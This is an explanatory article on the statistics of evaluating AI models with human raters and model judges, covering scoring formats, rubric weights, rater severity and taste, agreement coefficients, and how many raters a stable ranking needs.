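# Human raters and model judges: how the scorer, the number of scorers and the rubric weights affect AI model rankings

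## What is measured when a person or a model scores AI outputs?

Researchers and companies rank AI models by giving them the same tasks and comparing the results. When each task has one right answer, as in arithmetic, a program can count the correct answers. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it. Much of what people want from one, such as a summary of a contract or advice to a tenant, has no single right answer, so a rater has to read the outputs and judge them. Raters used to be people, but careful human reading is slow and expensive, so many raters are now model judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models.

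A ranking based on these scores reflects both the models being ranked and the people or models that scored their outputs. Separating the two influences requires a few terms and one equation.

### One output at a time, or two side by side

In pointwise scoring, the rater sees one output and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one.

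A model judge may get little guidance on how to score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the judge must rate a response from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return only a whole number. The prompt doesn't define the difference between a 70 and an 80, so two judges can follow it and still give the same response different scores. The matching pairwise prompt requires only a choice between two responses, so the judge doesn't have to decide what a 70 means.

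The best-known pairwise ranking with human raters is Chatbot Arena, a public website. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

The scoring format affects the results even when the outputs and the judges stay the same. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gave five model judges 403 pairs of responses, in which one response made proper use of what the system knew about the user and the other did not. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5, they rated the right one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9% and reversed the order in about 1%. Frequent ties are to be expected on a scale with five steps. When the judges compared the two responses directly,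 they chose correctly in 89.0% of pairs.

Comparisons can also depend on which output the judge sees first. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four model judges compare a dozen AI systems with a fixed opponent, in both orders. A system shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system shown second. The advantage reached 25 points for one system, so it does not cancel out in a ranking unless the evaluator runs both orders.

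### Rubrics, and how scores become a ranking

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output, with a scale or a number of points for each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, while an analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks the task into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer states the notice period or cites the right law.

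Someone then has to turn the marks into one number per model. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, uses a common method for yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion has a weight, and the score for a task is the total weight of the criteria the output passed, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An output that passes criteria worth 5 and 2 and fails one worth 3 scores 7/10. The model's score is the average of its task scores, with every task counting equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

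The table illustrates an analytic rubric with mean scores for three invented models, whose answers people scored from 1 to 5 on three criteria.

| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Total (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.47 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.80 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.40 |

The models rank B, A, C. Model A is the most accurate by a wide margin but comes second because the total gives completeness and clarity as much weight as accuracy. Different weights can change the order.

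Pairwise votes need a different step, since they contain no scores to average. Most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets out. It assigns each AI model a hidden strength θ, and the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

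A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and ranks the models by strength. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale that is easier to read. On the *RSI Arena* (2026) leaderboard, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win only 64% of their head-to-head votes if the two write in the same style.

### The parts of a score

Educational testers have long treated a mark as a sum of separate influences, and the same bookkeeping works for AI outputs. When a rater scores a model's output on one item (one task or question), the score is

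score = overall mean + model quality + item difficulty + rater severity + model-by-rater interaction + noise

Anand uses a version of this equation in which the AI system is the thing being measured, and splits the noise further, into effects such as a system being unusually good at one item and a judge giving a different score on a second run. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), similarly recommends explicit statistical models that divide up the variation in benchmark results and estimate how hard each item is.

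The overall mean is the average of all scores, 3.56 in the example. Item difficulty is lower for hard questions, where every model does worse. Severity is the rater's general tendency to score low or high, and it is negative for strict raters and positive for lenient ones. The interaction is how much a rater favours or marks down a particular model beyond that general tendency. For example, a rater who likes long answers will favour a model that is wordier than the rest.

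To see which terms can change a ranking, subtract one model's score from another's, for the same item and the same rater:

score of B − score of A = difference in quality + difference in interaction + difference in noise

The overall mean, the item's difficulty and the rater's severity cancel out because they are the same on both sides of the comparison. If the people in the example had all been half a point stricter, the totals would have been 2.97, 3.30 and 2.90, and B would still lead. But B leads A by only a third of a point, so a rater who favoured A by more than that, and treated B and C as before, would rank A first.

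Differences in rater strictness cancel out only if every rater scores every model. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions by teams, four people scored the same proposals, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because all four scored every proposal, these differences shifted every team's average by the same amount. If the strictest rater had scored half the teams and the most lenient rater the other half, the averages of the two halves would have differed by more than two points, even with no difference in the work.

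Scoring more items reduces noise, because lucky and unlucky items offset each other, but it doesn't reduce the interaction between judge and model. A judge with a taste for one model's style applies that taste to every item, and Anand confirms algebraically that only adding judges reduces this term. With a single rater, model quality and the interaction are always added together, so no calculation on that rater's scores can separate them.

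Anand had nine model judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5 on questions from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, two widely used sets of open-ended requests. Differences between the systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores (the average squared distance from the mean). Nearly all the rest came from the question, the judge, or some combination of them. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which adds disagreement, but the figure is still a reason not to read much into a single score.

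The results are less extreme for student essays, perhaps because students differ from each other more than current AI models do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve model judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays, three times each. Differences among the essays and among their set topics accounted for 60% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 17%, the judge-by-essay interaction for 14%, and differences between repeated runs for 8%.

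The additive equation is an approximation, and it is less accurate at the ends of a scale. On a five-point scale, for example, a lenient rater cannot add a point to a 5. Severity can also vary with quality. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that the model judges were harsher, relative to human raters, on good essays than on poor ones. This brings the scores closer together, which does not change their order by itself but makes it easier for noise to do so.

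### Level and order

Two raters agree in level if they give each output the same score, and in order if they rank the outputs the same way. If the second rater always scores one point higher than the first, they agree in order but not in level.

| Output | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between the columns is 1, the maximum on a scale from −1 to 1, because the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. However, the raters never give the same score. They would therefore seem interchangeable to someone who read only the correlation, but would seem to have nothing in common to someone who counted matches.

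Three statistics recur in studies of raters, and they treat this case differently.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement in categories, corrected for luck. The correction matters because two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random will still agree 82% of the time. If Po is the observed share of agreements and Pe the share expected by chance, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the five pairs, Po is 0 and Pe is 0.20, so kappa is −0.25, which is worse than chance. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between three experts who marked each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. Of the 54 model judges tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, but only 27 of those also agreed with the experts about as well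 as the experts agreed with one another.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. An ICC of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variance reflects the outputs and one-fifth the scoring. It has two main forms, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write as

consistency ICC = output variance / (output variance + noise variance)

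absolute-agreement ICC = output variance / (output variance + rater variance + noise variance)

Rater variance here means the spread in the raters' severity. In the five pairs, the output variance is 1.3, the rater variance is 0.5 and the noise is zero, so the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.72. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that the raters differ in severity. An ICC can also describe either one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, and the two are easy to confuse. For the four raters in *Too Late to Prune*, it was 0.17 for one rater and 0.44 for the average of all four.

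Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 means that half the pairs match. If a second rater ranked the example's models A, B, C instead of B, A, C, one of the three pairs would be reversed, which is enough to lower tau from 1 to 0.33. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports tau between the human ranking on Chatbot Arena and rankings from a model judge that compared every model with one fixed opponent. Across a dozen choices of opponent, tau ranged from 0.43 to 0.54, which means the judge's ranking and the human ranking put roughly three in four pairs of models in the same order.

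Whether raters need to agree on order or on the scores themselves depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, explains that raters need only agree on order to pick the highest-rated faces, but must agree on the scores themselves to pick every face above a fixed score. Similarly, an AI leaderboard only requires raters to agree on the order of the models. If a company releases a model only when its answers average 4 out of 5, raters must agree on the scores themselves, because otherwise a change of rater can change the company's decision with no change in the model.

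In real data, scorers can differ widely in level while differing little in how well they order outputs. Sunkavalli's twelve judges ranged from 30 points more lenient than the human reference to 189 points more severe on a 1,000-point scale, yet their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Human raters can also drift in level. In the Arena votes, Chen and colleagues followed unchanged pairs of models and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In their account, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a personal threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. A rising threshold therefore produces more rejections without changing which answer looks better. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes showed no trend.

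Raters can also be similarly severe on average but disagree about whose work is better. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models on 120 essays by students of Chinese. The models differed less than the humans in average severity (a variance of 0.036 against 0.091 on story-writing tasks), although the human figure is based on only two people. The models disagreed more than the humans about which students had done better. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the reliability of the students' ranking was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models.

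## What can scores from one human show?

When one person scores everything, there is no second set of scores to compare, so Cohen's kappa and the ICC cannot be calculated.

Designs like this are common where qualified raters are scarce. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 health studies in which people scored language models' answers. Of these, 22 used only one or two raters, but the published counts don't separate one from two. The review left out studies whose main purpose was to choose between models, so it is only indirect evidence about rankings. An earlier review of 142 health studies, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), found that the median number of raters was lowest in studies of clinical decision support, where a bad answer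 can do serious harm. The reviewers suspect that raters qualified for that work are hard to recruit and expensive.

### Taste and quality

If one person had produced all the scores in the example, model B's lead over model A, 3.80 to 3.47, would combine any difference in quality with any special liking the scorer has for one model's kind of answer. "Quality" here means the average verdict of all the people who might reasonably have done the scoring. The scores would be the same if B were 0.33 better and the scorer had no special liking for either model's answers, if the models were equally good and the scorer's taste for B's manner added 0.33, or if A were 0.10 better and that taste added 0.43.

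The influence of one scorer's taste is a problem only if the ranking is meant for other people. An editor choosing a writing assistant for personal use wants the ranking to reflect their own taste.

Raters' tastes can differ enough to reorder a whole leaderboard. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all of eight models' attempts to sum up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. One rater's ranking of the models closely followed the number of emojis they used (a correlation of 0.95), while another's had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.26). No two raters ranked the models similarly (Kendall's tau was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 for the three pairs). If the first rater had worked alone, an analyst could have seen that scores rose with the number of emojis, but not that the other raters didn't share this preference.

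At the other extreme, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Any one of them would have produced nearly the same ranking as the others. A study with a single scorer could resemble either case, and readers can't tell which from its scores alone.

### The margin of error with one rater

It is possible to calculate how much a single rater's taste adds to the uncertainty of a comparison, given an estimate of how much tastes vary. The calculation splits the noise in a score into two parts. The model-by-item effect is a model's being unusually good or bad at a particular item. The residual is whatever else affects one rating, such as the rater's mood. When the same person scores both models' outputs on an item, three things can push the gap away from the true difference in quality: the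 model-by-rater effect (the rater's taste), the model-by-item effect and the residual. Each enters once for B and once, independently, for A. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so each effect counts twice. Averaging then divides each variance by the number of separate draws. A new rater brings a new taste, a new item brings a new model-by-item effect, and every rating brings a new residual. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the measured gap, is therefore

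SE = √[2 × (model-by-rater variance / raters + model-by-item variance / items + residual variance / ratings per model)]

Anand derives an equivalent formula for panels in which every judge scores every item, with the residual split further.

This example uses variances of 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5. The taste variance, 0.02, is by far the smallest, but with one rater it isn't reduced by averaging across raters. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error.

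| Design | Sum inside the brackets | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 100 items | 0.02 + 0.003 + 0.005 | 0.237 | ±0.46 |
| One rater, unlimited items | 0.02 + 0 + 0 | 0.200 | ±0.39 |
| Four raters, 25 items each | 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.005 | 0.161 | ±0.32 |

B leads A by 0.33. One rater can't establish that lead with 100 items, or with a million. Four raters who split the same 100 items between them can, just barely, and they do no more scoring in total than the one rater did. (The margins treat the variances as known. Estimating them from only four people would widen the last one.)

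An analyst who has only the one rater's scores will probably calculate a smaller margin of error. The usual method is to calculate a standard error from the 100 item-by-item differences between B and A. This standard error includes the item and residual terms but not taste. It comes to 0.126, giving a margin of ±0.25, so B appears to win clearly. The calculation is correct for the narrower question of whether this rater would keep preferring B on more questions of the same kind.

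The two questions had very different answers in the emoji study. When Sadab and Sakhawat tested the 28 pairs of models across sentences, as most researchers would, 19 pairs differed significantly. When they treated the three raters as a sample from a wider population, no pairs did. Their published figures imply a model-by-rater variance of about 0.07, more than three times the value in the example. With that variance, one rater would have a margin of ±0.72 even with unlimited sentences, but the best and worst of the eight models were only 0.34 apart. Three raters are too few to estimate the variance precisely, but it would have to be much smaller for one rater to rank the models reliably.

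Model judges have the same problem when they score one output at a time. Anand puts the smallest gap that a single judge could detect, even with unlimited items, at 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the set of questions. The median of 60 improvements that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points. Weak and outdated judges on the panel raised the smallest detectable gap. When judges compared two outputs side by side instead, the system-by-judge variance fell to around a hundredth of the variance between systems, and one judge was enough to rank the systems reliably. All of those judges were models, so one person may not gain as much from comparing outputs this way.

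### What a single-scorer study can still check

Estimating the taste variance requires data other than the one rater's scores. Other parts of the error are easier to estimate, and there are three common ways to do it.

Having a rater rescore a sample after a delay measures the stability of their scores. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) uses the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (a rater agrees with their own earlier scores), reproducibility (different raters agree) and accuracy (the scores match a known standard). Rescoring separates a rater's lasting reactions from noise that changes from one occasion to the next.

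A rater can be consistent and still disagree with other raters. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100, and included some translations twice. Depending on the scoring format, a translator's two scores for the same text differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, while two translators' scores differed by 13.4 to 20.0. In all six set-ups, translators agreed with themselves more closely than with each other. They scored the repeats within one campaign, so memory may have made their scores more consistent.

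The contrast is sharper in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. Yet agreement between raters on similarity of meaning, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.33. (Alpha reads like kappa, but it handles any number of raters and ordered scales.)

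Stability can also vary between parts of a task. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) followed one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. Months later, the expert divided every myth in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. It therefore makes sense to check each criterion in a rubric separately. Instability is a good reason to distrust the scores, but finding none is little evidence that a second person would agree.

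Names alone can change scores, which is a reason to hide the models' names from raters. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages by humans and by AI chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when they were swapped, a shift of 13.7 percentage points for the same text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false names also shifted model judges' votes by up to 50 points.

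Blinding takes little effort when a study has only one rater, but many studies don't say whether they used it. Of the 142 health studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, 41 reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and 80 gave no information. Blinding removes the effect of a model's reputation, although a rater who knows the models well may recognise one from its habits. The rater's taste in prose can still affect the scores.

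**Having a second person score a subset** is the only one of the three that brings in another person's judgment, and how much it can show depends on the size of the subset. *MEMERAG* (2025), a collection of human judgments on answers that models wrote from supplied documents, has 250 answers in each language. For each language, three people labelled 10 of the answers, and one person labelled each of the others. Agreement on whether the answers were faithful to the documents was high (multi-rater kappa of 0.70 to 0.88), which is decent evidence that the instructions were clear. But the answers came from five models, so the shared subset held only about two per model, far too few to show whether an annotator favoured one of them.

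Suppose a second person scores both models on 20 of the 100 items, and the analyst compares the two people's B-minus-A gaps. With the variances from the example, differences in taste would make those gaps differ by about 0.28 (one standard deviation), but residual noise alone would make them differ by about 0.32. If the second person scored all 100 items, the noise would fall to 0.14, but the analyst would still be comparing only two people, who could easily have the same taste.

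Still, a second rater can expose a problem that one rater's scores would not reveal, however careful that rater was. In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) asked three experts to score 30 AI-written reports on racial disparities in criminal sentencing, using a nine-part rubric with scores from 0 to 1. The average score was high, at 0.88, but agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.08, and it was negative for two of the three pairs. Alpha may have been low partly because the reports were so alike. On one criterion, every expert gave every report full marks, which left no differences to agree about. But on the criterion about reconciling different statistical methods, the experts' scores for the same report had a standard deviation of 0.35, which is large for a 0-to-1 scale. Komarla and Szymanski attributed the disagreement to ambiguity in the rubric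 and set the human scores aside.

### Reliability of one rater and of an average

An average of several raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's, by a predictable amount. In Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, trained raters scored 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Three of the four raters scored each sentence on three criteria. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of reliability, was 0.49 to 0.55 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

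The Spearman–Brown formula connects the two. Let V be the variance of real differences between outputs and E the variance of one rater's errors. The reliability of one rater is r = V / (V + E). Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + E/k). Writing this in terms of r gives

reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

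For interpretive accuracy, r was 0.545. With three raters, the formula gives 1.635 / 2.09 = 0.78, the value the study reports. The two weaker criteria, where r was 0.492, would need ten raters to reach 0.90.

The formula also works in reverse, so one rater's reliability can be calculated when a paper reports only the reliability of the average. If the average of k raters has reliability R, one rater's reliability is R / (k − (k − 1) × R). The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an averaged ICC of 0.996, which gives about 0.97 for one rater. The difference is larger when agreement is weaker. If a team measures 0.78 for the average of three people and then has one of them score the next thousand outputs alone, the reliability of those scores is about 0.55.

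The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that additional raters are as good as the existing ones and that their errors are independent. Three doctors from the same department may share a preference, and averaging their scores will not remove it. Han and colleagues also used a consistency ICC, which ignores differences in raters' severity and is meant for a fixed group of raters who score every output. Their raters rotated, so a sentence's average depended partly on which three people rated it, and the published figures may be somewhat high.

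These coefficients describe how well raters distinguish individual outputs, but a leaderboard compares each model's average over many outputs. Averaging reduces a rater's random errors but doesn't remove a steady preference for one model. A rater with a mediocre ICC whose errors are mostly random can therefore rank models better than a rater with a higher ICC whose errors mostly favor one model.

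### When the author alone checks a model judge

Studies often use one human scorer to check whether a model judge can be trusted with the rest of the scoring. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four models point out that a correlation may not be causal. Half of the 480 responses answered an academic question and half answered a request for management advice. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, scored every response from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as cautious.

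Okumura then scored 50 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The two agreed on 90% of them and never differed by more than a point, giving a kappa of 0.786. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. With only 50 responses, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa of roughly 0.61 to 0.96.

So the judge applied the rubric to those 50 responses much as the rubric's designer did. Nobody else scored them, so we don't know whether another economist would have agreed with Okumura. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. The judge may have been too generous in all five, too harsh in all five, or some of each. All 50 responses were Opus's own answers to requests for advice, so the check can't show whether the judge scored the other three models the same way or favoured its own answers. Okumura acknowledges that there was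 only one evaluator, that the sample was narrow and that the judge might favour models from its own family.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The study's main finding is that the models were cautious in 92% to 100% of responses to academic questions but only 7% to 18% of responses to requests for advice. A few one-point errors can't produce a difference that large; the judge would have had to misread most of the academic responses. Small errors could much more easily change a ranking of the models. When asked for advice, Opus was cautious in 11 of 60 responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 60, and a judge slightly harsher on Gemini could account for some of that gap. None of the 50 responses came from Gemini. Okumura found no significant difference between the models on requests for advice and doesn't rank them.

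### Reliability coefficients from one fixed judge

Internal consistency coefficients are a type of reliability coefficient that needs neither a second rater nor known correct answers, which makes them tempting for single-scorer studies. They measure the extent to which an output that does well on one criterion also does well on the others. For yes-or-no criteria, the standard version is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which test designers use to check whether people who do well on one exam question also tend to do well on the others.

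Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that people shouldn't read such a coefficient as a property of the judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts on 180 of them, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

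KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would thus have had a "reliability" of 0.52, which many people would take as a sign of a poor judge.

The figure is low because of how Zhu built the answers, and it can be calculated without a judge. A standardised version of KR-20 is the Spearman–Brown formula with criteria in place of raters. The average correlation between the ten claims in Zhu's set was 0.098, and ten criteria with that correlation give 0.98 / 1.882 = 0.52.

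The ICC has a similar weakness, since it is also a share of variance. A scorer whose errors have a variance of 0.5 will have a reliability of 0.75 on outputs with a variance of 1.5, but 0.17 on outputs with a variance of 0.1. The scorer is equally accurate in both cases, but the second set of outputs is harder to tell apart. In Zhu's simulations, the KR-20 of a judge with a 4.72% error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on a varied set of answers, slightly higher than the 0.451 that a judge with half the error rate scored on a less varied set.

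Errors can even raise the coefficient. If a judge favours an answer overall and therefore passes it on criteria it should fail, its verdicts on that answer become more consistent. When Zhu scattered errors at random at the judge's real rates, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The real judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised the coefficient to 0.522. Zhu notes that the near-perfect match with the correct verdicts is partly a coincidence for this reason. A single human scorer could get high internal consistency in the same way, through a halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences the verdict on every criterion.

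Zhu's evidence comes from one judge and one artificial set of answers, but the central point follows from the design. One judge with one prompt provides no variation between scorers, so its errors are mixed into the differences between answers and between criteria. Separating them requires correct verdicts for at least some of the outputs, or a change of scorer or prompt. Zhu had the correct verdicts and could measure the judge's errors directly. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

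## How many raters does a stable ranking need?

An evaluator with a budget for a thousand ratings could collect one rating on each of a thousand answers or ten on each of a hundred, and could divide the work among two raters or fifty. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested such options experimentally.

### Stable ranking probability

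The researchers used translations of 181 documents from 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems (each count includes one human translation). Professional translators marked each error as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into a score. Three translators rated each translation, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. Having three ratings per translation let the researchers simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, then check whether those studies agreed.

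Their measure of agreement is stable ranking probability, or SRP. Take two studies with the same design. The second confirms the first if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first comes out in the same order in the second, whether or not the difference is significant again. Then

SRP = ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first / all ordered pairs of studies

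Suppose a first study of the three invented models finds B significantly better than both A and C, but can't separate A from C. A second study confirms this result if it ranks the models B, A, C or B, C, A. Any other order fails, with no partial credit. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because many of the systems were so far apart that almost every simulated study ordered them correctly, so Kendall's tau could vary little. One loophole in SRP is that a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically, because it has no findings that a second study could contradict.

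How translations were assigned to raters made a large difference. Random assignment can give a lenient rater more of one system's output than another's. Giving each rater the same number of outputs from every system prevents this. Giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same document also removes the effect of a rater who is strict about, say, legal prose. This grouping roughly doubled SRP for German compared with no grouping, and it generally beat balancing the numbers alone.

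Later translation studies have moved from giving one rater all the versions of a text to showing those versions together. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) checks whether annotators treat different translations of a text consistently, which it calls crucial for a fair comparison. Zouhar and colleagues also measure stability, but by comparing the ranking from part of their data with the ranking from all of it. This shows whether the evaluator collected enough data, but not whether a new set of translators would produce the same ranking.

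Rankings for German were more stable when raters scored equal shares of the documents, but those for Chinese were more stable when a few raters scored most of them. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to how the raters disagreed. Two Chinese raters ranked the systems quite differently on a single document (an average tau of 0.29, against 0.40 for German) but agreed well over all the documents they shared (0.85, against 0.69). A Chinese rater with a large share of the documents therefore produced much the same ranking as any other, while a rater with a small share produced a noisy one. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with training to reduce the noise. Equal shares seem safer, since an evaluator rarely knows in advance that the raters will agree overall.

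Normalising the scores gave a modest gain in well-grouped, balanced studies and a much larger one in weaker designs, where the evaluator had not grouped the translations or had let a few raters do most of the rating. The best method was the Z-score, which subtracts a rater's average from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. The division stops raters who use a wide range of scores from dominating the average. When every rater scores every system on the same documents, only the division can change the ranking.

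Finally, Riley and colleagues compared collecting one rating per translation with collecting two. They used half as many documents in the studies with double ratings to keep the total number of ratings equal. Rankings were consistently more stable with single ratings.

The standard-error formula for the invented models gives the same answer. If two of the four raters score each of 50 items, instead of one rater scoring each of 100, the number of ratings stays the same, but the margin grows from ±0.32 to ±0.35, which is too wide to establish B's lead of 0.33.

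All these results come from ratings by trained professionals who mark errors under detailed guidelines, and Riley and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other raters or tasks. They also point out that a stable ranking can be wrong. An evaluator who hired the same person every time would get a very stable ranking, but it would reflect that person's taste.

### When more ratings per item help

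Raters do a different job in several simulation studies that seem to recommend the opposite, with ten, 25 or even 100 ratings per item. They label items such as social media comments, and each model is scored on how well its own labels match the human ones. The human labels serve as the answer key, and noise in an answer key is a separate problem.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and used them to generate any number of artificial ones. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters, and model B drew from a distorted version, so A was better by construction. They then examined how much data a statistical test would need to detect the difference.

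The number of ratings needed depended on the metric. One metric, mean absolute error, is the distance between the model's average answer and the human average on each item, averaged over all items. Another counts the items on which model A is closer to the human average than model B. Suppose A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If a fresh set of ratings changes A's error to 0.11, the mean absolute error changes too, but A still wins the item. More ratings per item make the individual errors more stable, which helps the first metric more. Most such small changes don't affect the count of wins, so it benefits more from extra items. With mean absolute error, even a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item.

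A follow-up paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used categorical labels and total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. The table gives the smallest budget at which the test detected that B was worse when B's answers contained 30% noise.

| Human labels | Model must match the most common label | Model must match the spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
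| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

A model can only match the spread of opinion on an item if several people have given an opinion. Matching the most common label works differently, because voting can hide the very difference the test is looking for. In these simulations the models also gave several answers per item and took a vote among them. The more answers B gave, the more often its noise lost the vote, and B caught up with A. With 2,500 toxicity ratings, A scored higher than B in 86% of simulations when each of 2,500 items had one rating, but in only 23% when ten items had 250 ratings each. (With only ten items, many of the remaining simulations were presumably ties.)

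In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. This is reasonable advice for testing whether models reflect the range of human opinion, but applying it directly to a leaderboard would be a mistake. A budget of 500 ratings at 80 per item covers only six conversations. Six were enough in the simulator because it mixed the same proportion of noise into every item, whereas real models do well on some topics and badly on others. For the spread of labels, the confidence intervals were also narrowest at ten or fewer ratings per item, which favors fewer raters per item.

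### Raters who score more than one item

These simulations treated each rating as independent, as if a new person had supplied it. In practice, the same people rate many items and bring the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling real ratings together with the raters' identities.

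A rater's lasting habits, such as personal taste, average out only over more people, not over more items. If each of 125 items had 40 ratings and every rating came from a different person, averaging would divide the variance from these habits by 5,000. If the same 40 people rated all 125 items, averaging would divide it by only 40. An analysis that treats those 40 people's ratings as independent divides by 5,000 instead of 40, which makes differences appear significant too easily.

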